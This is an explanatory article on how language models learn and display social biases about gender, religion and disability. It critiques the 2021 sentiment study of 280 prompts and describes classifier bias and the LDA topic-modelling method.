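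The researchers took an early version of the model and edited the documents it would train on next. Wherever a document mentioned a profession for which the model showed bias, they replaced the pronouns that fit the stereotype with the opposite ones. They then repeated that stretch of training with the edited documents and with the originals, three times each because identical runs gave slightly different results. The edited text reduced the bias for both male and female stereotypes in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Biderman and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2023 with Pythia.

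Since the two conditions differed only in the pronouns, this is good evidence that the pairing of pronouns and professions in text causes some of the bias, though it doesn't cause all of it. In a parallel experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in a batch that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The model learned fewer of the facts, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half. If stereotypes work the same way, deleting each sentence that pairs "Muslim" with "terrorist" would leave a fair amount of the association in place.

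These edits covered short stretches early in training, so their effect on a finished model is uncertain. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, instead trained small models from start to finish on a corpus of about 100 million words. This is practical because a small model needs about 30 hours of computing on one graphics processor, while BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, needs more than 500. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59 per cent larger.

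Training on the balanced corpus clearly reduced bias on two standard tests, which measure whether a model gives stereotypical sentences a higher probability than their opposites. With enough training, the model's language ability nearly matched the original's. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the balance mattered more than the extra text.

Both experiments concern gender, where "he" and "she" are easy to swap, but it's much less obvious what to swap for "who uses a wheelchair". For ethnicity, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, tried removing text instead. They used a classifier to find Common Crawl sentences that portray a group negatively, and discarded enough to bring these down to at most 1 per cent for each group. "Terrorist" then appeared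 in sentences with "arab" at 46 per cent of its former rate, while "generosity" became slightly more common. Because of the cost, they didn't train a model on the filtered text. The experiments on gender suggest that such a model would associate Arabs with terrorism less strongly, though perhaps not by as much as the word counts fell.

### Do models mirror the corpus or exaggerate it?

A model exaggerates a stereotype, which researchers usually call bias amplification, when the gap between groups is larger in its output than in the corpus. In the toy example, a model that mirrored the corpus would produce 12 and 3 arrests per 100 completions, while one that amplified the gap might produce 20 and 1. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites several earlier studies for the view that models typically exaggerate. It also points to a preference for text written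 by language models over text written by people, a bias that is unlikely to come from the training data.

Other measurements fit mirroring better. When Nadkarni and colleagues changed the pronouns in the text, the bias moved in the same direction. Trhlik and colleagues compared 16 standard models and found that those with better language skills tended to have more bias, with a correlation of 0.75. This is roughly what one would expect if learning the corpus well includes learning its stereotypes. But a model with very weak language skills can't show a consistent preference for the stereotypical version of a sentence, so the tests may produce some of the correlation.

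*Cross-Care* gives some evidence that models don't simply mirror the corpus. The larger models followed its ranking of gender groups less closely than the smaller ones did, though this doesn't necessarily mean they exaggerated it.

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, reports a larger departure from the patterns in training text. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes, and it fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Soetan changed the patient's race and gender in 98 real sentences and measured how the probability of certain words changed. Of the 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to the differences in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, but the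 model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

Soetan calls this amplification, but a reversed association is not a larger one, so the result doesn't measure exaggeration. If the model's associations had no relation to the notes, about 16 of the 32 would be reversed by chance, which isn't far from the 21 that were. The patients' race also came from hospital records that Soetan matched to the notes, so a note counted as being about a Black patient may not mention race, and the model may never have seen "refused" near the word "Black". The model had also learned from general text before it saw any hospital notes, and some of its associations presumably come from there. The result is still a good reason to doubt that this model simply copied the associations in its notes.

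The way software picks words can also widen the gap between labels. Magee and colleagues, for example, limit the choice to the 50 most likely tokens. If those 50 carry 80 per cent of the probability for both labels in the toy example, the software scales them up to 100 per cent. "Arrested" then rises from 12 to 15 per cent for one label and from 3 to 3.75 per cent for the other, so the gap grows from 9 points to 11.25. The effect on rarer words can be larger. If "stabbed" is the 40th most likely word after one label and the 70th after the other, it can appear at that point only after the first, even if its original probability is almost the same for both.

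On this evidence, models learn many of their associations from the corpus but don't reproduce its counts exactly. It is still unclear how much they exaggerate these associations on average. A convincing measurement would need to use the same context, words and counting method for both the corpus and the output.

### Associations from later training

The models in the 2021 study were trained only to continue text. Chatbots also go through instruction tuning and safety training to make them follow requests and avoid harmful output. Developers train them on example answers, and often on judgements about which of two answers is better. People or other models produce these examples and judgements, so they can contain their own stereotypical associations.

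Chen and colleagues looked for such changes in versions of Meta's Llama 2 that had undergone different kinds of further training. In English, every version ranked women higher relative to men as typical patients than the original did, and ranked Black people lower. The original version of Qwen1.5, a Chinese model, favoured Asian people, while the chat version favoured Indigenous people. None of the training methods brought the rankings closer to the real prevalence of diseases. The methods also mostly changed the output in the language of the preference data, so a correction made in English may do little for a user writing in French.

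*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that instruction tuning had mixed effects on cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning and not stereotypes about groups. One example is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Instruction tuning increased all three measured biases in the model T5, but in OLMo it increased one and reduced the other two. Whether later training increases or reduces a bias therefore seems to depend on the model, the training examples and the bias.

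Models can also learn stereotypes from text that other models wrote, which developers use in training and which is becoming more common on the web. A model trained on such text learns any distortion that the earlier model's choice of words introduced. In the example above, the new training text would lack "stabbed" after the second label, so the next model would be even less likely to produce it there. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the term "fairness collapse" for the hypothesis that bias grows when models train repeatedly on generated text.

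## An experiment with 280 prompts, scored for sentiment

In 2021, Magee and colleagues tested eight models that had no instruction tuning or safety training, so the models' output is fairly direct evidence of what a model learns from text alone. Four were versions of GPT-2, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The other four were GPT-Neo models, an open-source counterpart to GPT-3 released in March and April 2021, with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers tested every combination of their labels and published enough figures for a reader to check most of their conclusions, some of which don't fit the figures.

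### Choosing the labels

Every prompt describes one person as a "man", "woman", "transgender person" or just "person", and may add a religion, a disability or both. Religion has seven options (five religions, "atheist" and no mention) and disability has ten (nine labels and no mention). Combined with the four terms for the person, these options give 280 prompts, from "A man" to "An atheist woman with OCD". If "atheist" counts as a religion, 216 prompts name both a religion and a disability, 60 name one of the two, and 4 name neither. Each model generated 100 sentences for each prompt, for a total of 224,000 across all models.

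In the companion article, Robertson and colleagues explain that they took their disability labels from the style guide of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, whose wording they saw as a compromise between scientific and everyday language. The models had written about equipment when prompted with "disabled" on its own. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of technical writing in the training text, where the word means "switched off". They therefore put a word for a person in every prompt.

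This solved the immediate problem but limited what the experiment could find. English also uses "blind" and "deaf" as metaphors, mostly unflattering ones, as in "blind to the consequences". Robertson and colleagues argue that such phrases add to the stigma around disability even when they don't describe a disabled person. A model could use these metaphors constantly and still score perfectly on the 280 prompts.

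The experiment left out ethnicity, even though it belonged to a larger project on disabled people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds in Sydney. Robertson and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers had already studied race and gender in language models much more than religion and disability. Ethnic labels also change meaning from country to country. "Asian" usually refers to people of East Asian heritage in Australia and mainly to South Asian communities in the United Kingdom, while blackness in Australia overlaps with Indigenous identity in ways that American categories don't capture. A low score for "an Asian woman" would be evidence of bias, but it would be unclear which women the bias concerned.

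This is a reasonable argument, but it also applies to the religious labels. People associate "Muslim" and "Hindu" with particular countries and ethnic groups, and models presumably learn similar associations. The experiment therefore mixed ethnicity in with religion rather than excluding it.

### From sentences to scores

Magee and colleagues used the same sampling settings throughout, including limits of 50 candidate tokens for each draw and 50 tokens for each text. They took the settings from a guide to text generation and expected storytelling software and chatbots to use similar ones.

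They scored the sentences with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that its developers had trained further on sentences from film reviews. The classifier's documentation, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives its accuracy as 91.3 per cent on test sentences of that kind. For each sentence the classifier produces two raw numbers, $z_+$ for positive and $z_-$ for negative, and a function called softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

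$$s=\frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+e^{z_-}}$$

Raw numbers of 2 and −2 already give a score of 0.98, so most sentences score close to 0 or 1, even when a human reader would call them neutral. An average of 0.28 therefore means that roughly 28 per cent of the sentences sounded positive. Magee and colleagues also tried a sigmoid function, which gives less extreme scores, and a classifier from the NLTK software library, which human reviewers found less accurate. They report the softmax scores and say they checked the sigmoid ones for consistency.

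Their definition of bias comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. The idea is to change one label in a prompt and compare the two distributions of scores. If $S(x)$ is the score of a random completion of prompt $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same prompt with the label changed, the distance between the distributions is

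$$W_1=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U[0,1]}\,\bigl|\,P(S(x)>\tau)-P(S(\tilde{x})>\tau)\,\bigr|$$

For each cut-off $\tau$ between 0 and 1, we can compute the share of each prompt's sentences that score above it. The distance is the average absolute difference between the two shares over all cut-offs, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 continue "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, and did the same with "an accountant" in place of "a baker". The continuations about the baker were more positive, and the distance was 0.13.

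Magee and colleagues simplified this to a comparison of averages. They used a t-test for two prompts and an analysis of variance for several, with p < 0.001 as the threshold for bias. Comparing averages can miss a difference in spread, such as when one group gets both very positive and very negative sentences while another gets mild ones. But when nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, the average determines most of the distribution, so the simplification probably lost little information.

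### Which labels scored low

The average over all sentences was 0.28. The table gives the average for each label across all eight models.

| Religion | Score | Disability | Score | Gender | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 0.37 | with Down Syndrome | 0.34 | person | 0.32 |
| atheist | 0.34 | none | 0.31 | transgender person | 0.31 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | with OCD | 0.30 | woman | 0.26 |
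| Christian | 0.27 | with quadriplegia | 0.30 | man | 0.22 |
| Hindu | 0.25 | who uses a wheelchair | 0.29 | | |
| none | 0.23 | autistic | 0.28 | | |
| Muslim | 0.21 | blind | 0.27 | | |
| | | with schizophrenia | 0.26 | | |
| | | deaf | 0.25 | | |
| | | disabled | 0.22 | | |

The differences within each of the three categories were statistically significant. "Muslim" had the lowest score of any religion in seven models and tied with "Christian" in the eighth. Even for "Buddhist", the classifier rated only a little over a third of the sentences as positive, probably both because the models wrote grim sentences about everyone and because the classifier marked neutral sentences as negative.

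The written accounts of the results don't always match these averages, which are the better guide. Magee and colleagues write at one point that every disability label scored below no disability, but "with Down Syndrome" scored above it, as they acknowledge in their conclusion. They also write that mentioning no religion was preferable to mentioning any, but only "Muslim" scored below no mention. Robertson and colleagues report that scores were especially low for physical disabilities, but the two physical labels, for quadriplegia and wheelchair use, were in the upper half of the disability labels.

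Person-first labels such as "with OCD" averaged about 0.30, and identity-first ones such as "deaf" about 0.26. No condition appears in both forms, so the difference could reflect the disabilities rather than the wording. Magee and colleagues therefore compared identity-first wording with the equivalent "with a disability" wording in GPT-2. The person-first version scored consistently higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that wording matters is weak.

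### Combinations of labels

Before the experiment, Magee and colleagues predicted that some combinations would score badly in ways that weren't evident from the individual labels. They compared each prompt that names a religion and a disability with the averages for its three labels. Of these prompts, 19 scored below all three averages and 2 scored above all three: "An atheist person with Down Syndrome" and "An atheist transgender person with Down Syndrome".

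They describe the 19 as 8.8 per cent of 252 prompts, but 19 out of 252 is 7.5 per cent. The 8.8 per cent figure fits the 216 prompts that name both a religion and a disability. There are 252 prompts that name a disability, with or without a religion, so using that total was probably a slip. A more awkward problem is that two of the 19, "A blind Muslim person" and "A blind Muslim transgender person", averaged 0.22, above the 0.21 for "Muslim". On the published averages, those two can't have scored below all three of their labels.

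There is also a question about what the comparison shows. A prompt made of three low-scoring labels will tend to score lower than each of them even if the labels have entirely separate effects that simply add up. To find a bias specific to the combination, one can predict each score by adding the effects of the separate labels to the overall average:

$$\text{predicted}=0.28+(g-0.28)+(r-0.28)+(d-0.28)$$

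Here $g$, $r$ and $d$ are the averages for the gender, religion and disability labels. For "A disabled Muslim man", the predicted score is 0.09 and the actual score was 0.10. This score is among the lowest in the study, but combining the labels adds no bias beyond the bias against each one. Of the 19 prompts, 13 scored within 0.02 of their prediction, which is about as close as averages rounded to two decimals allow.

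The largest exception is "A blind Hindu woman", with a predicted score of 0.22 and an actual score of 0.16. "A deaf Hindu woman" also scored 0.16, against a prediction of 0.20. Magee and colleagues used a different test and picked out the same two prompts, the only ones that scored lower than each of their labels alone and every pair of those labels. Both also scored lower in larger models, although scores generally rose with model size. This is the study's best evidence of intersectional bias in the strict sense, but it is modest, because each prompt's average comes from 800 sentences and some of the 216 prompts would differ from their predictions by chance.

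Among the 60 prompts with two labels, five scored lower than either label alone: "A Hindu man", "A Muslim man", "A Muslim woman", "A disabled man" and "An autistic woman". None scored higher than both. A developer who knew how a model treated each label could have predicted its treatment of most combinations fairly well, but would still have had to test all of them to find the exceptions.

### Larger models and a larger corpus

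Magee and colleagues expected bias to shrink in larger models and in models trained on more varied text. GPT-Neo's corpus, The Pile, was 20 times the size of GPT-2's, and its makers had paid some attention to bias. Average sentiment scores rose from 0.26 for GPT-2 to 0.30 for GPT-Neo, and from 0.27 for models with under 500 million parameters to 0.29 for larger ones. But a higher average doesn't mean a smaller gap between groups. The gaps below come from averaging the published scores of the four models in each family.

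| Comparison | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| "Man" minus "person" | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| "Transgender person" minus "person" | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Buddhist minus no religion | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Muslim minus no religion | about 0 | −0.05 |
| Down Syndrome minus no disability | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| "Disabled" minus no disability | −0.08 | −0.09 |

The low score of "Muslim" relative to no religion comes entirely from GPT-Neo. In GPT-2, prompts without a religion scored just as badly. But GPT-2 still scored "Muslim" 0.15 below "Buddhist", so the equal scores suggest that a prompt with no religion is a poor baseline, not that GPT-2 was fair to Muslims. A short opening like "A man" could easily begin a crime report, and the scores for such prompts may reflect that more than the absence of a religion.

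Prompts with the label "transgender person" dropped an average of 49 places out of 280 between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a fall that is harder to explain away. Magee and colleagues also write that the gap for "disabled" grew in GPT-Neo, but their test of the change was not significant (p = 0.10).

Size had a similarly mixed effect. Larger models had wider gaps for "man", "transgender person", "Buddhist" and "with Down Syndrome", but no significant change for "Muslim" or "disabled". The two model families differ in more than their training data, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect. Still, the results don't support the hope that more text and more parameters alone would remove these biases.

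### Changing the context

The researchers also tested whether the biases persisted in a different setting. They put "Once upon a time," before the prompts and ran them through the smallest GPT-2 model. Its average sentiment score rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

| Label | Without the opening | With "Once upon a time" |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| woman | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| transgender person | 0.34 | 0.39 |
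| Buddhist | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Muslim | 0.20 | 0.33 |

"Man" went from the lowest gender score to the highest. The score for sentences about transgender people rose by 0.05 and fell only relative to the other genders, although Magee and colleagues write that the opening made these sentences more negative. For religion, the opening raised "Buddhist" and "Muslim" by the same 0.13, so the gap between them stayed at 0.17. The other religions, "atheist" and no religion all scored between 0.40 and 0.42, which left "Muslim" clearly the lowest.

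Magee and colleagues call biases that depend on context "weak" and those that don't "strong". On this evidence, the bias behind the low score for men is weak. This fits their suggestion that "A man" tends to lead into a news report, which a fairy-tale opening rules out. The bias against Muslims looks strong, although one model and one opening make for a limited test. In smaller experiments, they also tried the openings "In today's news," "Thankfully," and "I am", and the results mostly resembled those with no opening. Lengthening the prompt is therefore not enough to change the rankings, and the content of the opening matters.

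In another experiment, Magee and colleagues put three example texts about "a person" in front of "A disabled Muslim man", the lowest-scoring prompt for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. The average score rose from 0.118 to 0.478, close to the 0.504 for "a person". They ran only ten trials, and an average of ten scores that are mostly near 0 or 1 can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction. The improvement is therefore probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The new sentences also copied the examples so closely that they were of little use. Such copying can make the scores for different groups similar simply because the model ignores who the prompt describes.

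### What the scores measure

All of these results depend on the sentiment score. To find out what affects it, Magee and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a sentence's score from seven variables: whether the prompt specified a gender, a religion or a disability, the lengths of the prompt and the sentence, and the sizes of the model and the corpus. Together these explained 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

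That is about what one would expect, because when scores are nearly all 0 or 1, most of the variation is between sentences for the same prompt. The differences between religions, including the gap of 0.16 between "Buddhist" and "Muslim", account for only 1 or 2 per cent of the total. The regression also includes only whether a prompt mentioned a religion, not which one, so the high scores for "Buddhist" and the low ones for "Muslim" largely cancel out.

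It is more worrying that sentence length accounts for most of what the whole regression explains. Longer sentences scored lower, with a correlation of −0.23, which when squared gives about 5 per cent of the variation. Longer prompts led to somewhat shorter sentences, so labels such as "transgender person" and "with Down Syndrome" may score high partly because they are long, a possibility that Magee and colleagues raise. But if "A man" leads a model to write news reports, and news reports have long sentences, then sentence length is part of how the label affects the score, and adjusting for it would hide some of the bias.

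The regression's coefficient for model size is printed as 0.42, which is probably a misprint. It would be the largest of the seven coefficients, yet Magee and colleagues describe the effect of model size as minor. With the printed t-value of 16.8, it would also imply a margin of error several times that of any other variable. A coefficient of 0.042 would fit both the description and the other margins of error.

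#### Biased classifiers

A more basic problem is that the label itself may affect the classifier's score. Hutchinson and colleagues gave simple, non-toxic sentences to Perspective API, the toxicity classifier. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

Bare sentences exaggerate the effect because they give a classifier no other context. When Hutchinson and colleagues replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 sentences from Reddit with phrases for disabled people, toxicity scores rose by an average of only 0.007 for phrases that disability guidelines recommend and 0.057 for phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person". A Google sentiment classifier had similar problems.

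*Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis and Toxicity Detection Models* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) tested DistilBERT, the type of classifier used on the 280 prompts. On a scale from −1 to 1, sentences of the form "I am a ... student" averaged about −1.0 with disability terms and 0.6 with ordinary adjectives such as "tall". The effect was again much smaller in real text. In sentences from Twitter, the averages were −0.64 and −0.47, a gap equivalent to about 0.085 on the scale from 0 to 1.

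In the 280-prompt study, "disabled" scored 0.09 below no disability, almost the same amount. The comparison is rough, since Venkit and Wilson used other terms, including "depression", and the gap on Twitter fell short of their strict significance threshold. Even so, the similarity means the classifier alone could have produced a difference as large as the one the study attributes to the language models. There is less evidence about religion. Hugging Face warns that this version of DistilBERT rates "This film was filmed in France" at 0.89 and the same sentence about Afghanistan at 0.08, so the word "Muslim" may well affect its scores too.

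Magee and colleagues were aware of the risk and analysed the sentences both with and without the prompt, though they don't specify which version the published averages use. Removing the prompt only partly solves the problem, because a completion can repeat the label or mention a mosque. Hutchinson and colleagues avoided the problem more thoroughly by having BERT fill in the blank after phrases for people with and without disabilities, then scoring each predicted word in the neutral sentence "A person is ...". The text given to the classifier therefore didn't include the disability phrase. Most of the disability phrases still produced more negative words. This is better evidence than the 280-prompt study that language models themselves associate disability with negative things, though it concerns a different model.

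Another safeguard is to use several classifiers with different weaknesses. Huang and colleagues added a simple one that counts positive words $p$ and negative words $n$ from a list and gives a score of $p/(p+n)$. It classified about 70 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 93 per cent for a classifier based on BERT, but it has no learned associations with any group. If both classifiers find a gap between groups, classifier bias is a less likely explanation.

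The choice of tool can even reverse which group appears to fare worse. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) compared the toxicity of GPT-3's completions for prompts about women and men. The ratio was 1.83 with one classifier and 0.85 with another. Sampling settings also mattered. GPT-2's completions for Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as those for Hinduism at 10 tokens, but only 3.8 times at 40. Magee and colleagues used one length and one set of settings, so their rankings might have differed somewhat with others.

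#### Newer classifiers

Replacing DistilBERT with a modern language model doesn't remove the problem. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven language models for the sentiment towards the person named. The answers changed with the name, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing the politicians' names with invented ones reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

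Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate the hatefulness of up to 5,990 social media comments. They used a statistical method that separates how hateful a comment is, based on human ratings, from how strict each rater is. Strictness changed with the group the comment targeted in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models rated comments targeting Muslims as more hateful than their general strictness would predict, and most rated comments targeting gay people as less hateful than predicted. If such a model scored the completions for the 280 prompts, it might well overstate the hostility of those about Muslims.

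Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and miss prejudice that doesn't sound rude. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments (comments prejudiced against disabled people), many of them patronising rather than openly hostile. Disabled participants rated their toxicity at 7.07 out of 10 on average, while three commercial toxicity classifiers averaged 2.46. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found that four language models recognised terms related to autism but often missed what made a comment offensive, because they relied heavily on keywords. The text about Down Syndrome in the 280-prompt study could therefore contain a fair amount of condescension despite its relatively high score.

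A negative score also doesn't show who did what in a sentence. One of GPT-Neo's completions describes a deaf Muslim person who was assaulted in Melbourne and is suing the city for failing to step in. A classifier would probably give a low score both to this completion and to a sentence in which the same person committed the assault.

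## How topic models find themes in generated sentences

After scoring the generated sentences for sentiment, Magee and colleagues fitted topic models to the completions for three of their 280 prompts to find out what the sentences were about. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known topic modelling method. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) presented it as a way to describe large collections of text.

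LDA treats a document as a bag of words, so it uses only how often each word appears and ignores word order. "The officer attacked the man" and "the man attacked the officer" have the same bag of words, so LDA can't distinguish victims from culprits any better than a sentiment score can. The researcher decides what counts as a document, which for generated text is usually one completion.

### The assumptions behind LDA

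LDA is based on a very simple account of how documents are written. Neither people nor language models write this way, but software can work backwards from finished texts to the topics that would best explain them. In *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths describe this account roughly as follows.

1. Each topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A crime topic might give "police" a probability of 5 per cent and "surgery" almost none.
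2. For each document, draw a mixture of topics, such as 80 per cent crime and 20 per cent medicine.
3. For each word in the document, draw a topic from that mixture.
4. Draw the word itself from that topic's distribution.

With $T$ topics, and $z_i$ for the topic behind word number $i$, the probability of a word is

$$P(w_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{T}P(w_i\mid z_i=j)\,P(z_i=j)$$

If "police" has a probability of 0.1 per cent in the medical topic, its probability in the example document is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 4 per cent.

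A word can be prominent in more than one topic. "Attack" could have a high probability in both a crime topic and a medical one, because of heart attacks. The other words in the document usually determine which topic applies. A document can also mix topics, whereas some simpler models give each document only one. Blei and colleagues found this too limiting for large collections of documents, though it may be reasonable for a completion of one or two sentences.

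The mixtures in step 2 come from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible set of shares $p_1,\dots,p_T$. With a single setting $\alpha$ for all topics, it is

$$\text{Dir}(p_1,\dots,p_T)\propto\prod_{j=1}^{T}p_j^{\alpha-1}$$

The formula favours mixtures in which one or two topics have nearly all the weight if $\alpha$ is below 1, and even mixtures if it is above 1. In the calculations, $\alpha$ works like the prior in the log-odds score, adding $\alpha$ imaginary words from every topic to each document.

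A second Dirichlet prior, with a setting called $\beta$, adds $\beta$ imaginary occurrences of every vocabulary word to each topic. Griffiths and Steyvers explain in *Finding scientific topics* (2004) that a larger $\beta$ leads to fewer, broader topics. For scientific papers, a large value might produce topics that cover whole disciplines, while a small one might produce topics that cover specific areas of research.

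Steyvers and Griffiths report that $\alpha=50/T$ and $\beta=0.01$ work well for many collections. That advice suits long documents and many topics much better than generated sentences. With five topics, $\alpha$ would be 10, which adds 50 imaginary words to every document. A sentence with 15 usable words, all from the crime topic, would get an estimated crime share of only (15 + 10)/(15 + 50), or 38 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the estimate would be 95 per cent.

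### One step of Gibbs sampling

Fitting an LDA model means working out which topic probably produced each word. The rest of the model follows from these assignments. Nobody can do the calculation exactly, because with $T$ topics and $n$ words there are $T^n$ possible sets of assignments. For five topics and 12,000 words, that number has more than 8,000 digits.

Griffiths and Steyvers get around this with Gibbs sampling. The software gives every word in the collection a random topic, then goes through the words one at a time. It takes the current word out of the counts, works out how well each topic fits it given the assignments of all the other words, draws a new topic at random with those probabilities, and puts the word back. The probability of choosing topic $j$ is proportional to

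$$\frac{n_{wj}+\beta}{n_{j}+W\beta}\times\frac{n_{dj}+\alpha}{n_{d}+T\alpha}$$

Here $n_{wj}$ is the number of times the word has topic $j$ anywhere in the collection, $n_j$ is the total number of words with topic $j$, and $W$ is the vocabulary size. In the same document, $n_{dj}$ is the number of other words with topic $j$, and $n_d$ is the total number of other words. The left fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic, and the right fraction how common the topic is in the document.

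In an invented example, the current word is "police" and there are two topics, A and B. The sentence containing it has three other words, two assigned to A and one to B. Elsewhere in the collection, "police" accounts for 8 of the 40 words in A and 1 of the 40 in B. The vocabulary has 20 words, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.01.

| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| How typical "police" is of the topic | (8 + 0.01)/(40 + 0.2) = 0.199 | (1 + 0.01)/(40 + 0.2) = 0.025 |
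| How common the topic is in the sentence | (2 + 0.1)/(3 + 0.2) = 0.656 | (1 + 0.1)/(3 + 0.2) = 0.344 |
| Product | 0.1308 | 0.0086 |
| Probability (product divided by the sum of both) | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The software will therefore almost certainly put this "police" in topic A. The word itself is the main reason, since the left-hand fraction alone would give topic A a probability of 0.89. But if all three of the other words in the sentence were in topic B, they would outweigh it, and the probability of topic A would fall to 0.20.

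The software goes through every word in the collection many times. Researchers discard the results of the early passes because they reflect the random start. Words that often appear together gradually end up with the same topic, because each assignment makes similar assignments more likely elsewhere.

Researchers use the final counts to estimate the probability of each word within a topic, which is the left-hand fraction, and each topic's share of a document, which is the right-hand fraction. Both fractions now include the current word in their counts. If "police" goes to topic A, its estimated probability in that topic is 9.01/41.2, or 22 per cent, and A's share of the four-word sentence is 3.1/4.2, or 74 per cent.

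Steyvers and Griffiths tested the procedure on 16 tiny artificial documents that mixed two topics. One topic contained "money", "loan" and "bank", and the other contained "river", "stream" and "bank". Each word had a probability of one third in its topic. After 64 passes, the method had recovered the right words for both topics, including the shared word "bank". The estimated probabilities were fairly rough in such a small collection, ranging from 0.25 to 0.40.

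A published topic list normally shows only the ten or so most probable words, which can be a small part of the topic. In four topics that Steyvers and Griffiths print from a collection of educational texts, the top ten words account for between 28 and 68 per cent of the probability. "Topic" is only a convenient name. Blei and colleagues make no claims about what topics are beyond their usefulness for describing word probabilities, so a person still has to decide whether a list amounts to a theme.

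### Variational inference in gensim

Magee and colleagues fitted their models with gensim, a free Python package. Rehurek (2011) adapted the package's LDA code, *ldamodel.py*, from a script by Hoffman, Blei and Bach in *Online Learning for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2010). The code uses variational inference instead of Gibbs sampling, so it fits a model by optimisation rather than random sampling.

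The exact answer to the fitting problem is a complicated probability distribution in which every word's topic depends on every other's. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q$ that treats the word assignments, the document mixtures and the topics as independent of one another. The software then adjusts $q$ until it is as close as possible to the exact answer, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't calculate that divergence directly, but it can make it smaller by raising a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

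$$\log p(w)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(w,z,\theta,\phi)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z,\theta,\phi)]$$

Here $w$ stands for the words, $z$ for their topics, $\theta$ for the document mixtures and $\phi$ for the topics' word probabilities. The gap between the two sides equals the divergence.

In the "police" example, Gibbs sampling randomly assigns the word to topic A or topic B. Variational inference instead splits the word between them, for example 0.94 to A and 0.06 to B, and adds those fractions to the counts. It then recalculates the splits from the new counts and repeats.

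Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler distribution introduces some bias, but cite evidence that the method is as accurate as sampling and faster. *Online but Accurate Inference for Latent Variable Models with Local Gibbs Sampling* (2016), however, reports that Gibbs sampling predicts unseen text better. Speed matters when modelling millions of Wikipedia articles, but either method takes little time on a few hundred generated sentences, so there is little reason to give up accuracy for speed.

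Gensim's default settings also suit large collections. It processes documents in chunks of 2,000 and makes one pass unless the user sets more. Each prompt in the 2021 study had at most 800 completions, which would fit in one chunk, so the 15 passes that Magee and colleagues chose would update the topics only about 15 times. That may well be enough, and a researcher can check by running 100 passes to see whether the lists change.

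### Preparing the sentences

Before fitting a topic model, researchers decide which words to keep. The words of the prompt are the first candidates for removal. If every text begins "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia", "Jewish" and "quadriplegia" will appear near the top of every topic's word list and push out words that the language model generated. Magee and colleagues presumably removed the prompt, since "quadriplegia" is in none of the five lists for this prompt and "jewish" is in only one.

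A researcher can cut the opening words from each text or delete those words wherever they occur. Cutting only the opening keeps later mentions, such as a Muslim neighbour who appears in a completion about a Muslim man. Deleting the words everywhere gives cleaner word lists, but it would hide, for example, a tendency to bring Muslims into stories about Jewish people.

Stop words, such as "the", "of" and "not", are so common that they can dominate topics without indicating a subject. Standard lists of words to remove cover the obvious ones, and researchers often add words that are common in their own collection. Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017), in *Pulling Out the Stops*, found that removing these extra words after fitting the model gives similar results to removing them before. They also consider removal afterwards more transparent, because the fitted model still contains the words and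 a reader can see what the researcher took out.

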